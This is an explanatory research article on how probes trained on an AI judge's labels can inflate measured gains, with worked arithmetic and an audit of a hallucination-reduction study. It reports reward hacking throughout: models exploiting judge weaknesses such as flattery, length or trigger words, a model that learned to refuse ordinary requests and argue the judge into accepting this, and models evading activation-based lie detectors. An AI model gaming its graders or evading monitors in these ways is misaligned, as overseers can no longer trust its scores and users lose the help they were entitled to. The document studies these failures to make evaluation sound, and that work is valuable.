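# Independent judges and fixed thresholds in evaluating probe-based methods

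## What a probe, a judge and a threshold do in an evaluation

A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model and predicts some property of the model's output, such as whether a claim is false. Researchers use probes to catch errors, choose among candidate answers, withhold answers that are probably wrong, and supply the reward when they train a model further. For example, in *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes to imitate the grades given by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then used the probes' scores as the reward for training a smaller model to make fewer false claims.

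A probe needs labelled examples, which a judge supplies. The judge may be a language model, a fixed metric, a program that runs tests, or a person. A judge also scores the finished method, and it is often the same one that supplied the labels. Anyone reading that a probe reduced false claims by a third therefore needs to know which judge counted the false claims and how the researchers set the threshold at which the probe acts.

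### A running example

A language model answers factual questions. Judge A, a second language model with access to web search, marks each answer true or false. The researchers collect 3,500 marked answers and divide them into 2,000 for training, 500 for calibration and 1,000 for evaluation. (The example is fictional, with counts small enough to check by hand.)

As the model processes text, each of its layers turns every token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers. These numbers are the activations. The researchers record the list at one layer, at the last token of the answer. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

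p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ the logistic function, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the score tends to be high on answers that judge A marked false and low on answers that judge A marked true. These marks are the training labels, and judge A is the training judge. The probe has no other information about which answers are true, so if judge A marked a true answer false, the probe trains on that mistake.

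*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probes used activations taken after the model had read the question but before it produced any tokens.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training answers, so a fair test uses held-out data, meaning answers not used in training. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses 70% of each dataset for training and 30% for testing. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) is stricter and runs the selected probe on the test data exactly once. Different questions can still share a fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a probe partly on questions of the form "Who is X married to?", which can ask about the same marriage from either side. They removed training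 questions that also appeared in the test set and made sure that no X in a training question was the answer to a test question.

The probe gives each answer a score. In the example, the method withholds an answer and prints "I don't know" when the score is above a threshold. The researchers choose the threshold on the 500 calibration answers, aiming to withhold about one in ten of the answers that judge A marked true, and arrive at 0.6. They score the 1,000 answers in the evaluation set only after choosing the threshold, and they compute the reported result on that set. In a variant that needs no threshold, the model writes ten answers to each question and the method picks the one with the lowest score.

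### Counting what the probe flags

On the evaluation set, judge A marks 400 answers false and 600 true. The probe flags the 360 answers that it scores above 0.6. Judge A marks 300 of those false and 60 true.

Precision is the share of flagged answers that were false, which is 300 of 360, or 83%. Recall is the share of false answers that the probe flagged, which is 300 of 400, or 75%. A "positive" here is a false answer, so a "false positive" is a true answer that the probe flagged. The false-positive rate is the share of true answers that the probe flagged, which is 60 of 600, or 10%.

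Precision depends on how common false answers are. If the evaluation set held only 100 false answers and 900 true ones, a probe with the same recall and false-positive rate would flag 75 false answers and 90 true ones, and its precision would fall to 45%.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be high even when a method misses most cases of a rare class. Gekhman and colleagues compared two ways of recognising correct answers in a set where wrong answers outnumbered right ones by roughly sixty to one. On the marriage questions, exact string matching was 99.1% accurate but found only 19.5% of the correct answers, because it rejected every rewording.

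AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Among five answers from the example, two false ones score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. They form six pairs of a false answer and a true one, and the false answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The full evaluation set has 400 × 600 = 240,000 such pairs. If the false answer scores higher in 216,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

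A good AUROC is compatible with a useless threshold. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half the conclusions did. The model answered yes every time, for an accuracy of exactly 50%. Yet the gap between its internal scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89. The ranking was good and the cut-off was in the wrong place. Moving it, with a value fitted on other logical structures than the ones under test, raised accuracy to 81%. (The score in this experiment was the model's own output margin, with no probe involved, but the arithmetic is the same for any detector.)

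It also matters which pairs go into the AUROC. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give a small case with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to one question are correct, and all ten score 1. One response to the other question is correct, and all ten score 0. Pooled together, the twenty responses give an AUROC of 0.9. Within each question it is 0.5, because every response has the same score, and the score is no help in picking one. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) writes the pooled figure as a weighted average:

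AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within questions) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between questions)

The running example has one answer per question, so λ is zero and the 0.90 comes entirely from comparing answers to different questions. It helps show whether the method can withhold answers sensibly, but not whether it can pick among ten answers to the same question. A probe that reads only the question cannot make that choice, but one that reads part of the answer sometimes can. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe scored the correct answer above an incorrect one to the same question in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, with a 95% interval from 64% to 83%.

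### Three quantities

All the counts so far take judge A's marks as the standard, so they measure how well the probe predicts judge A. They don't measure how well the probe predicts the truth, or how much the outputs improve when the method uses the probe. Papers sometimes switch between these three quantities within a paragraph.

Suppose a fact-checker goes through all 1,000 evaluation answers without making a mistake and finds that 420 are false. Judge A had passed 60 of these and failed 40 true answers, so it was right 90% of the time. Of the 360 answers that the probe flagged, 270 are false.

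| | By judge A's marks | By the fact-checker's |
|---|---|---|
| False answers in the evaluation set | 400 | 420 |
| False answers among the 360 flagged | 300 | 270 |
| Precision | 83% | 75% |
| Recall | 75% | 64% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 16% |
| True answers, as a share of all 1,000 | 60% | 58% |
| True answers, as a share of the 640 still given | 84% | 77% |
| Gain | 24 points | 19 points |

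The gain is the difference in score between outputs produced with the method and outputs produced without it. It describes the outputs, whereas precision and recall describe the probe, but all three change depending on who does the scoring. Judge A's 90% accuracy isn't enough to determine the right-hand column, which also depends on which answers judge A got wrong. The percentages also don't show that withholding reduced the number of true answers the model gave, from 580 to 490 by the fact-checker's count.

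Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a real system of this kind in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Their judge, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, marked names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers as supported or not.

The evaluation measured how well the probes agreed with labels from the judge, Claude. A linear probe on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also trained small add-on weights inside the model reached 0.90. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the linear probe caught 65% of the details that Claude had marked as unsupported.

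To test the judge, the researchers had a person label 50 details independently, and the person's labels matched the judge's in 84% of cases. They also planted 904 errors in text adapted from Wikipedia. Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered details. Both checks give evidence about how accurate the judge's labels are, but neither measures how accurate the probe is.

To test the effect on outputs, Obeso and colleagues made the model abstain on a set of short factual questions whenever a token's score passed 0.5. Accuracy on the questions it still attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, so correct answers dropped from about 21 per hundred questions to about 10. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Obeso and colleagues call the trade-off impractical where users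 expect both accuracy and help.

Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models and used a linear probe to pick one. Average accuracy was 23.7%, against 21.2% for the model's default answer. Picking the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, without a probe, reached 22.3%, and perfect picking would have reached 44.3%. So a probe can carry information about correctness and still miss most of the possible gain. The same judge, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, helped label the training answers and graded the test answers. However, it had a reference answer to compare with each time, and a hand check of 1,080 verdicts put its accuracy above 99%. This leaves much less room for judge error than there is in grading open-ended text.

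Even a perfect ranking may produce no gain. Zhou and colleagues imagine five responses to a question, four giving the same wrong answer with a score of 1 each and one giving the right answer with a score of 2. This ranks the right response above all the wrong ones, but if the method adds up the scores for each answer, the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2.

A probe that predicts labels well does not necessarily track the truth. Villuri and colleagues found that rule-of-thumb correctness labels created an apparent probe signal, which persisted when they tested whether the probe transferred.

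### Where the evaluation can feed on itself

One weak point is the judge. The probe was trained on judge A's marks, so if judge A also scores the outputs, the evaluation is circular. The 24-point gain may then be too high, because judge A's mistakes can enter both the labels and the score. The usual check is to score the outputs with an independent judge, judge B, which played no part in building the method and does not share judge A's mistakes. The fact-checker in the example is an ideal judge B, and real judges only approximate this ideal.

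The choice of threshold can also compromise an evaluation. The researchers in the example fixed 0.6 before they looked at the evaluation set. If they had tried twenty thresholds on those 1,000 answers and reported the best result, they would have used the evaluation set to build the method it was supposed to test. AUROC avoids this problem because it has no threshold to tune, but precision, recall, the false-positive rate and the gain from withholding all depend on one. A study can handle either the threshold or the judge correctly and still get the other wrong.

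Neuroscientists argued over a similar fault in 2009, when Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues published *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They called an analysis "circular" if its assumptions distort its results, and used "double dipping" for using the same data both to select what to analyse and to analyse it. They took brain scans of people judging pictures and used all the data to select the small volumes of brain that responded differently between conditions. Then they split the data, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. It identified both the kind of picture and the task with more than 90% accuracy. They repeated the analysis on random numbers and got equivalent results. When they used separate data for the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the kind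 of picture was about 75%, clearly above chance.

The practice was common. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one such analysis in 57 (42%) of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong, since the distortion might be small or might not affect the central result.

Reusing data is not always an error. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to the sweeping claim that using data more than once invalidates statistical inference. Under the narrower 2009 definition, reuse is an error only if the result would depend on the selection rule when there is no real effect.

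Kriegeskorte and colleagues most often recommend independent data as the remedy. In the running example, 1,000 new questions would fairly test a threshold tuned on the old ones. But if judge A marked the new answers too, the problem with the judge would remain.

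## Why the judge that trained the probe overstates the gain

In the variant of the running example where the probe picks one of N answers to each question, judge A tends to grade the picks too highly. This happens because the probe has learned which features of an answer raise A's grades, including some that shouldn't. A short calculation gives the size of the effect.

### The gain under any judge

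For the calculation, let each judge give an answer a number instead of a true-or-false mark, and turn the probe's score P round so that higher is better. Each judge's score is the answer's true quality Q plus that judge's error:

S_A = Q + E_A

S_B = Q + E_B

The variance of a quantity measures how spread out its values are, and its square root is the standard deviation (SD). The covariance of two quantities measures how much they rise and fall together. Here, all three are measured across different answers to the same question, because the method chooses among those answers.

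If probe scores are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score, the highest of N, is on average m(N) standard deviations above the mean, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four and 2.51 for a hundred.

The second step is to find how much of that advantage carries over to a judge's score. If the two scores are jointly normal, an answer that is one unit above average on the probe is, on average, Cov(S, P) / Var(P) units above average on the judge's scale. This is the slope of the regression line. Multiplying the slope by the winner's advantage, SD(P) × m(N), gives the expected gain under any judge:

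gain = Cov(S, P) / SD(P) × m(N)

Replacing S with Q in the same formula gives the gain in true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the special case in which the score used for selection is true quality plus independent noise. In that case, the real share of the winner's advantage is Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(noise)).

In a numerical example, quality has variance 1 and A's error has variance 0.5. The errors are unrelated to quality, but A's and B's errors have a covariance of 0.2 because the two judges sometimes make the same mistake. The probe reproduces A's score exactly, so P = S_A and its standard deviation is √1.5, or 1.22. The model writes four answers.

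| Measured by | Covariance with the probe's score | Gain at N = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.26 |
| True quality | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| Judge B | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 1.01 |

Judge A overstates the gain by 50%. Of the 1.26 points it measures, 0.84 are improved quality and 0.42 are A's error, which the method selected along with the quality. Judge B's estimate is closer but still 0.17 points too high, because B shares some of A's errors. If it shared none, its estimate would average 0.84.

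*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the highest-scoring of N answers is often one that the score overrates.

### Errors the probe can learn

In the opposite case, judge A has the same error variance of 0.5, but nothing in the model's activations predicts its errors, perhaps because A's web search fails at random. The probe cannot reproduce such errors, so with enough data it learns only quality, and P = Q. All three covariances and P's standard deviation are then 1, and the gain is 1.03 under A, under B and in true quality. A is as inaccurate as before, but its estimate of the gain is right on average. The real gain is also larger than 0.84, because the method no longer selects partly for A's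 mistakes.

Subtracting the true gain from the gain under A leaves the overstatement:

overstatement = Cov(E_A, P) / SD(P) × m(N)

So A's error matters only to the extent that it correlates with the probe's score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that adds the same amount to every answer does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. Most real cases lie between the two extremes. If the probe can learn half of A's error variance, the gain measured by A is 1.15 when the true gain is 0.92.

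When a judge marks answers true or false, random mistakes shrink the measured gain. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty judges in reinforcement learning, explains that if mistakes depend only on whether the answer is true, every real difference is multiplied by 1 − (share of false answers passed) − (share of true answers failed). In the running example, judge A passed 60 of the 420 false answers and failed 40 of the 580 true ones, so the factor is about 0.79. Random mistakes would have turned the real gain of 19 points into a measured gain of about 15. Judge A measured a gain of 24, so its mistakes must have tended to agree with the probe.

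A probe can learn a judge's mistakes from its training labels. Suppose A passes false answers more often when they sound confident. The labels then link confidence with truth. The model's activations very likely carry information about tone, so training gives that information some weight. The probe then scores confident answers higher, the method keeps them, and A approves them. Length, formatting and flattery can have the same effect. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the weaknesses that models exploit when a language model grades them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simple probes reading only the last token, or an average over tokens, were highly sensitive to length.

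Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) directly tested the difference between learnable and random error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They call an error systematic if it depends on the question or the answer even once the true verdict is fixed, and random if it doesn't. They used reinforcement learning to train small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer, and planted mistakes in the program. The models learned directly from this faulty judge, without a probe.

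Moderate random mistakes by the judge slowed learning but barely changed the final result. A rule that rejected correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid the format. Wrongly accepting answers was worse. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the judge accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", compared with 85.6% with a correct judge. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% as the model began writing Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. A trigger word that worked only half the time had no such effect.

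The judge's initial error rate didn't reliably predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when the judge wrongly accepted very few answers at first, because the model soon learned to produce more of them. Random errors can also be harmful. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed after the researchers flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions, though Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test with 40% flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards.

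### Why fresh questions don't help

Held-out questions guard against chance patterns in the training answers, but not against A's bias toward a confident tone, which also affects its scores on new questions. A probe that has learned this bias applies it to new questions too. In the worked example, the gain under A would again be about 1.26 on a new set of questions, and a larger set would make that estimate more precise without removing the bias.

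*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) shows this happening on questions quite unlike the training ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on medical questions. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, checked each response against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as satisfied. Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the model on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts with physician-written criteria. Both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded those responses.

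Both scores rose until around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall. The training judge's score kept rising, to 72%, and the gap between the two grew from 29 points to 44. On a second pair of datasets, in science, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Testing on new questions with only the training judge would have shown steady progress throughout.

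Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed difference in strictness between the judges cannot explain why one curve falls while the other rises, because it would only shift one curve up or down by a constant. They concede that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the model changed, which the two curves alone cannot rule out. They therefore also examined which criteria GPT-4o mini wrongly marked as satisfied and how the responses had changed, and both pointed to template-like shortcuts.

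### More optimisation, more error

The overstatement grows with m(N), the expected maximum in the formula. In the worked example, A's reading is 0.42 too high when the method chooses among four answers. With 100 answers, A's reading is 3.07 and the true gain is 2.05, an excess of 1.02. With 1,000 answers, the excess is 1.32. The growth is slow because m(N) is roughly √(2 ln N) for large N.

Reinforcement learning against the probe follows the same pattern at first. In an idealised version, the trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(βP), where a larger β means harder training, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the scores are jointly normal, the gain under any judge is

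gain = Cov(S, P) / SD(P) × √(2K)

where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The ratio between A's reading and the truth stays at 1.5, as it does with best-of-N, but the absolute excess keeps growing.

In both formulas true quality at least keeps rising. That depends on the normal distribution, under which the link between score and quality is as good among the very best scores as among ordinary ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example where it isn't. A model can give three answers to a question. A good one has quality 0.9 and score 0.62, and a middling one has quality 0.6 and score 0.48. Each turns up 49% of the time. The third turns up only 2% of the time, and it has the lowest quality, 0.4, but the highest score, 0.64. Over ordinary answers,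 score and quality are positively correlated. The averages under best-of-N follow directly from these figures:

| Answers to choose from | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Choosing among four answers helps, mainly by avoiding the middling one. A set of 100 includes the bad answer 87% of the time, and the bad answer is chosen whenever it appears. The score still keeps rising as the number of answers grows. A test on ordinary answers would probably miss this problem because they rarely include the bad one.

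#### The 2022 experiments

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this rise and fall in real language models. They studied reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. These predictions then serve as the reward for training another model. Collecting enough human preferences was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

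The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and declined. For best-of-n, this curve fitted the gold score well:

gold gain = d(α − βd), where d = √K

The first term is the straight-line growth that the normal model predicts. The second is the loss from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and it makes the gold score start to fall once d passes α / 2β. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then found that it also predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels raised the gold score and reduced its decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

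One sample question is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a small proxy model, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But at n = 30,000, the proxy's top answer was about potholes, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's. Results for single questions are erratic, so the decline in gold score is clear only in averages over many questions.

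In the study by Gao and colleagues, the proxy model corresponds to the probe. The gold model corresponds to a judge A that is never wrong, because it both supplied the labels and defined quality. The gap that Gao and colleagues measured is therefore the one between the probe's score and judge A's. A probe-based evaluation also has a second gap, between judge A and the truth. They name this second gap, between the labels and what people actually want, as the main limitation of their work.

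#### What later work found

Later studies confirmed the pattern and added exceptions. Khalaf and colleagues describe how, as selection gets stronger, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. In some of their own runs, with small reward models trained on noisy labels, not selecting at all worked best. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation even in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. This is a reason for caution about Prasad and colleagues' argument, made for their hallucination probes, that a very simple probe leaves less room for exploitation.

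Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested on 128 prompts not used to train the proxies, with 8,192 responses to each. The highest gold gain a proxy could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. More comparisons allow stronger selection, but each further improvement requires far more of them than the last.

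In these experiments, the gold model was right by definition. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. On held-out prompts, it took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied since the previous check, 25 steps earlier, and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

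GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria when it graded the untrained model's responses, but training then moved the model towards responses that GPT-4o mini misjudged. Gupta and Joshi cite another judge that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and only 17% from a stronger one. A check of judge A's accuracy therefore needs to include outputs from the finished method.

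Using a probe as a training reward gives the model another way to cheat. If the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, the model may learn to change its activations while writing the same falsehoods. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes earlier work with lie detectors in which training produced either real honesty or better evasion, depending on the set-up. Prasad and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, and *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) does the same. The reward then depends only on the text, but the model can still learn to write text that exploits any errors the probe learned from its labels.

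*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a probe's situation. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges on those scores, used the smaller judges as the reward for training other models, and tested those models on 1,000 held-out prompts. The large model corresponds to judge A, and the smaller judges correspond to the probe.

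When the smaller judges gave a score straight away, most of the trained models eventually earned the maximum of 9 from them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b, which had supplied the labels, fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Rescoring with gpt-oss-120b was enough to expose the problem in these runs. When the smaller judges were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores, and reasoned before scoring, the trained models scored highly with gpt-oss-120b too. The researchers read the outputs of the model that had done best and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests and persuade the judge that refusing was correct.

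## Tracing where each judge's verdicts have been used

A judge's mistakes can inflate a gain only through the stages where researchers used its verdicts, so the first step in checking a probe-based result is to list the stages in order and note whose verdicts were used in each. This information tends to be scattered through a paper. The model that labelled the data may appear in the methods section, and the model that graded the results in an appendix.

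### The seven stages

1. Filtering the data: whose verdicts decided which examples the researchers kept?
2. Labelling: whose verdicts did the probe learn to predict?
3. Choosing a layer, a probe design or a checkpoint (a saved stage of training): whose labels decided which version was best?
4. Setting the threshold: whose labels did the researchers look at when they fixed it?
5. Rewarding or selecting outputs: whose verdicts, or which probe, shaped the model or picked among its answers?
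6. Writing reference answers: who wrote them, and what was in front of the writer at the time?
7. Final score: who graded the outputs?

In the running example, judge A's name goes beside labelling (2,000 answers), the threshold (500) and the final score (1,000). It also goes beside selection, because the probe that withholds answers was trained on A's verdicts. In the audit, a probe, reward model or smaller judge counts as the judge whose verdicts it was trained on.

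A study can keep its data apart and still use one judge throughout, so it helps to record which examples each verdict was about separately from which judge gave it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses probes on a frozen small model to predict whether a response meets a given criterion. The researchers never used held-out examples to choose layers, thresholds or checkpoints, and they ran the held-out test only after fixing those choices. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the reference labels for both the held-out examples and the rest.

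### Direct and indirect influence

Judge A influences an output directly if its verdicts, or a probe trained on them, help determine the output at test time, for example by picking the best of ten answers, withholding an answer or inserting a correction. The influence is indirect if the verdicts only shaped the model's weights during training and the model then writes its answer with no probe running.

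Both direct and indirect influence can inflate the gain, as the formulas for best-of-N and reinforcement learning showed. A researcher can check for direct influence by turning the probe off, scoring the outputs again and seeing how much of the gain goes away. But indirect influence stays in the weights, and a model can pick up more from a judge than anyone intended. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's hidden traits can reach a model through the scores the judge gives.

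*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes an experiment that used features from a robot-control model's activations directly to choose among candidate movements, then judged the result separately by whether the simulated robot succeeded at its tasks. The chosen movements had much higher feature scores than randomly chosen ones, but the robot didn't succeed any more often. Anyone who looked only at the feature scores would have counted the selection as a success.

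### A worked audit

In *Features as Rewards* (February 2026), Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to get Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims in long answers, and to correct or withdraw those it still made. A judge with web search can check such claims, but the team estimates that using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reward for the first 300 steps of training would have cost at least $344,064, while their probes cost about $3,818. This difference is a good reason to train a probe on a judge's verdicts. It also explains why the same judge tends to be used again in the final evaluation, when there are far fewer outputs to grade.

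One probe finds the factual claims in Gemma's answer, and a second estimates whether each is false. When the second probe's score reaches 0.7, Gemma writes what Prasad and colleagues call an intervention, a short passage that corrects the claim, retracts it or stands by it. Two more probes grade the interventions, one for corrections and one for retractions. Their scores are the reward in training and help choose among 32 candidate interventions at test time.

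| Stage | What happened | Whose verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Two checks of each claim; if they disagreed, the label became "insufficient information" | Gemini |
| Labels for the detection probes | About 5 million claims from Gemma's answers | Gemini |
| Labels for the reward probes | About 660,000 corrections and retractions written by Gemma | Gemini |
| Choice of probes | Mainly by AUROC on validation data | Gemini |
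| Threshold | 0.7, "not tuned for evaluation" | No judge named |
| Reward | Probe score, with checks that the text was readable and specific | Gemini, through the probes; Gemma for the checks |
| Selection at test time | Which claims to challenge, and which of 32 interventions to use | Gemini, through the probes |
| Reference answers | None; the grader searched the web | None |
| Final score | False claims and interventions in answers to 999 held-out questions | Gemini |

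Almost every row involves Gemini's verdicts. The double check in the first row probably improved the labels, but it mainly catches random mistakes, not the systematic ones that a probe can learn.

The final score contains a smaller overlap, because the probe influenced which claims the judge reconsidered. When the probe flagged a passage that matched nothing on Gemini's list of false claims, the judge checked that passage again and could now call it false. Claims that neither the probe nor Gemini had flagged got no second check. The second check could only help the probe, so it may have raised the probe's measured precision, which was 85% on the answers with interventions inserted.

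#### The three parts of the 58%

The main result is a 58% reduction in false claims with best-of-32 sampling. The table breaks this down, using counts averaged over three runs. Each row adds one component, and the last column gives the reduction as a share of the original count of 17.5.

| | False claims per answer, by Gemini's count | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, without interventions in the text | 15.8 | 10 points |
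| Trained model, with interventions in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After allowing for what the interventions resolved and spoiled | 7.4 | 13 points |

The trained model on its own makes 10% fewer false claims, and the other 48 points of the reduction require running the probes alongside it. Gemini's mistakes could also have inflated some of the three parts more than others.

Gemini's influence on the 10 points is indirect. No probe alters the text, and the reward applied only to interventions, which Gemma wrote in a separate context, so the drop in false claims in its ordinary answers was a side effect. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the original 63.6, so the drop didn't come from saying less. The model could still have drifted towards claims that Gemini tends to accept, but training didn't reward it directly for doing so.

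The 35 points come from text written after an intervention. Once an answer contains a correction, the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of it. Gemini's influence here is partly direct, because probes trained on its labels decide where the interventions go. But much of the effect doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues report that the original model, with the probes and inserted interventions but without that training, already gets a reduction of about 25 points in this way. The number of claims per answer fell by only 7%, far less than the number of false ones. This count doesn't show whether the claims became vaguer, and vague claims are easier to support than precise ones.

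The last 13 points depend most on Gemini's judgment, because Gemini graded the interventions with the same rubric that had produced the training labels for the probes that chose them. On average, the interventions resolved 3.1 false claims per answer and spoiled 0.9 true ones, for a net benefit of 2.2. These figures depend on Gemini correctly identifying which claims were true. In these runs, the model corrected or retracted every claim that the probe had wrongly flagged.

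Suppose Gemini tends to call a certain kind of true claim false, and the probe has learned to do the same. When the probe flags such a claim and the model retracts it, Gemini records a false claim resolved, so the score rises even though the answer has got worse. Nobody has measured how many of the 3.1 resolved claims were really true, but if one in ten were, the net benefit would fall from 2.2 to about 1.6, because each of those claims would be subtracted instead of added.

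Choosing among 32 candidates contributes little to the headline reduction. With a single intervention each time, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 57%. Most of the direct influence comes from how the detection probe selects claims to challenge.

Selection matters more in a side experiment on the untrained model. Prasad and colleagues drew 256 interventions for each flagged claim and compared two ways of choosing one. Choosing with the probes raised the share of correctly flagged claims that Gemini judged resolved from about 17% to 34%, while choosing by Gemma's own 1-to-10 ratings raised it only to about 22%. They take this as a sign that Gemma's activations rank the interventions better than its stated ratings do. That may well be right, but only the probes had been trained on Gemini's grades (hundreds of thousands of them), and Gemini also judged the results. Some of the 12-point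 gap could come from the probes having learned how Gemini grades.

#### The blind preference test

Prasad and colleagues tested whether training had made the answers worse in some other way. They showed a judge pairs of answers to the same question, one from the original model and one from the trained model, in random order. Judging on accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity, it preferred the trained model's answer in 508 of 999 pairs (50.9%).

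The judge was again Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hiding which model wrote which answer prevents favouritism based on the label, but it does not change which qualities Gemini favours or which flaws it misses. With 999 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 54%, which is good evidence that there was no large loss of quality by Gemini's standards.

The test also used answers without interventions, so it covers the setting behind the 10 points but not the one behind the other 48. In about 3% of answers, a wrong intervention near the start disrupted the rest of the answer. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model retracted the claim that the case existed, then kept returning to the case and retracting what it had just written.

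#### The case for the result

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge the reuse. They write that because the evaluation uses the same prompts and tools as the data collection, "most labels are internally consistent by construction." This consistency is useful because a changed rubric would have made the probes look worse for reasons unrelated to their quality. But a judge that repeats its mistakes is also consistent, so consistency doesn't show how accurate the labels are. Three features of the study provide more direct evidence about accuracy.

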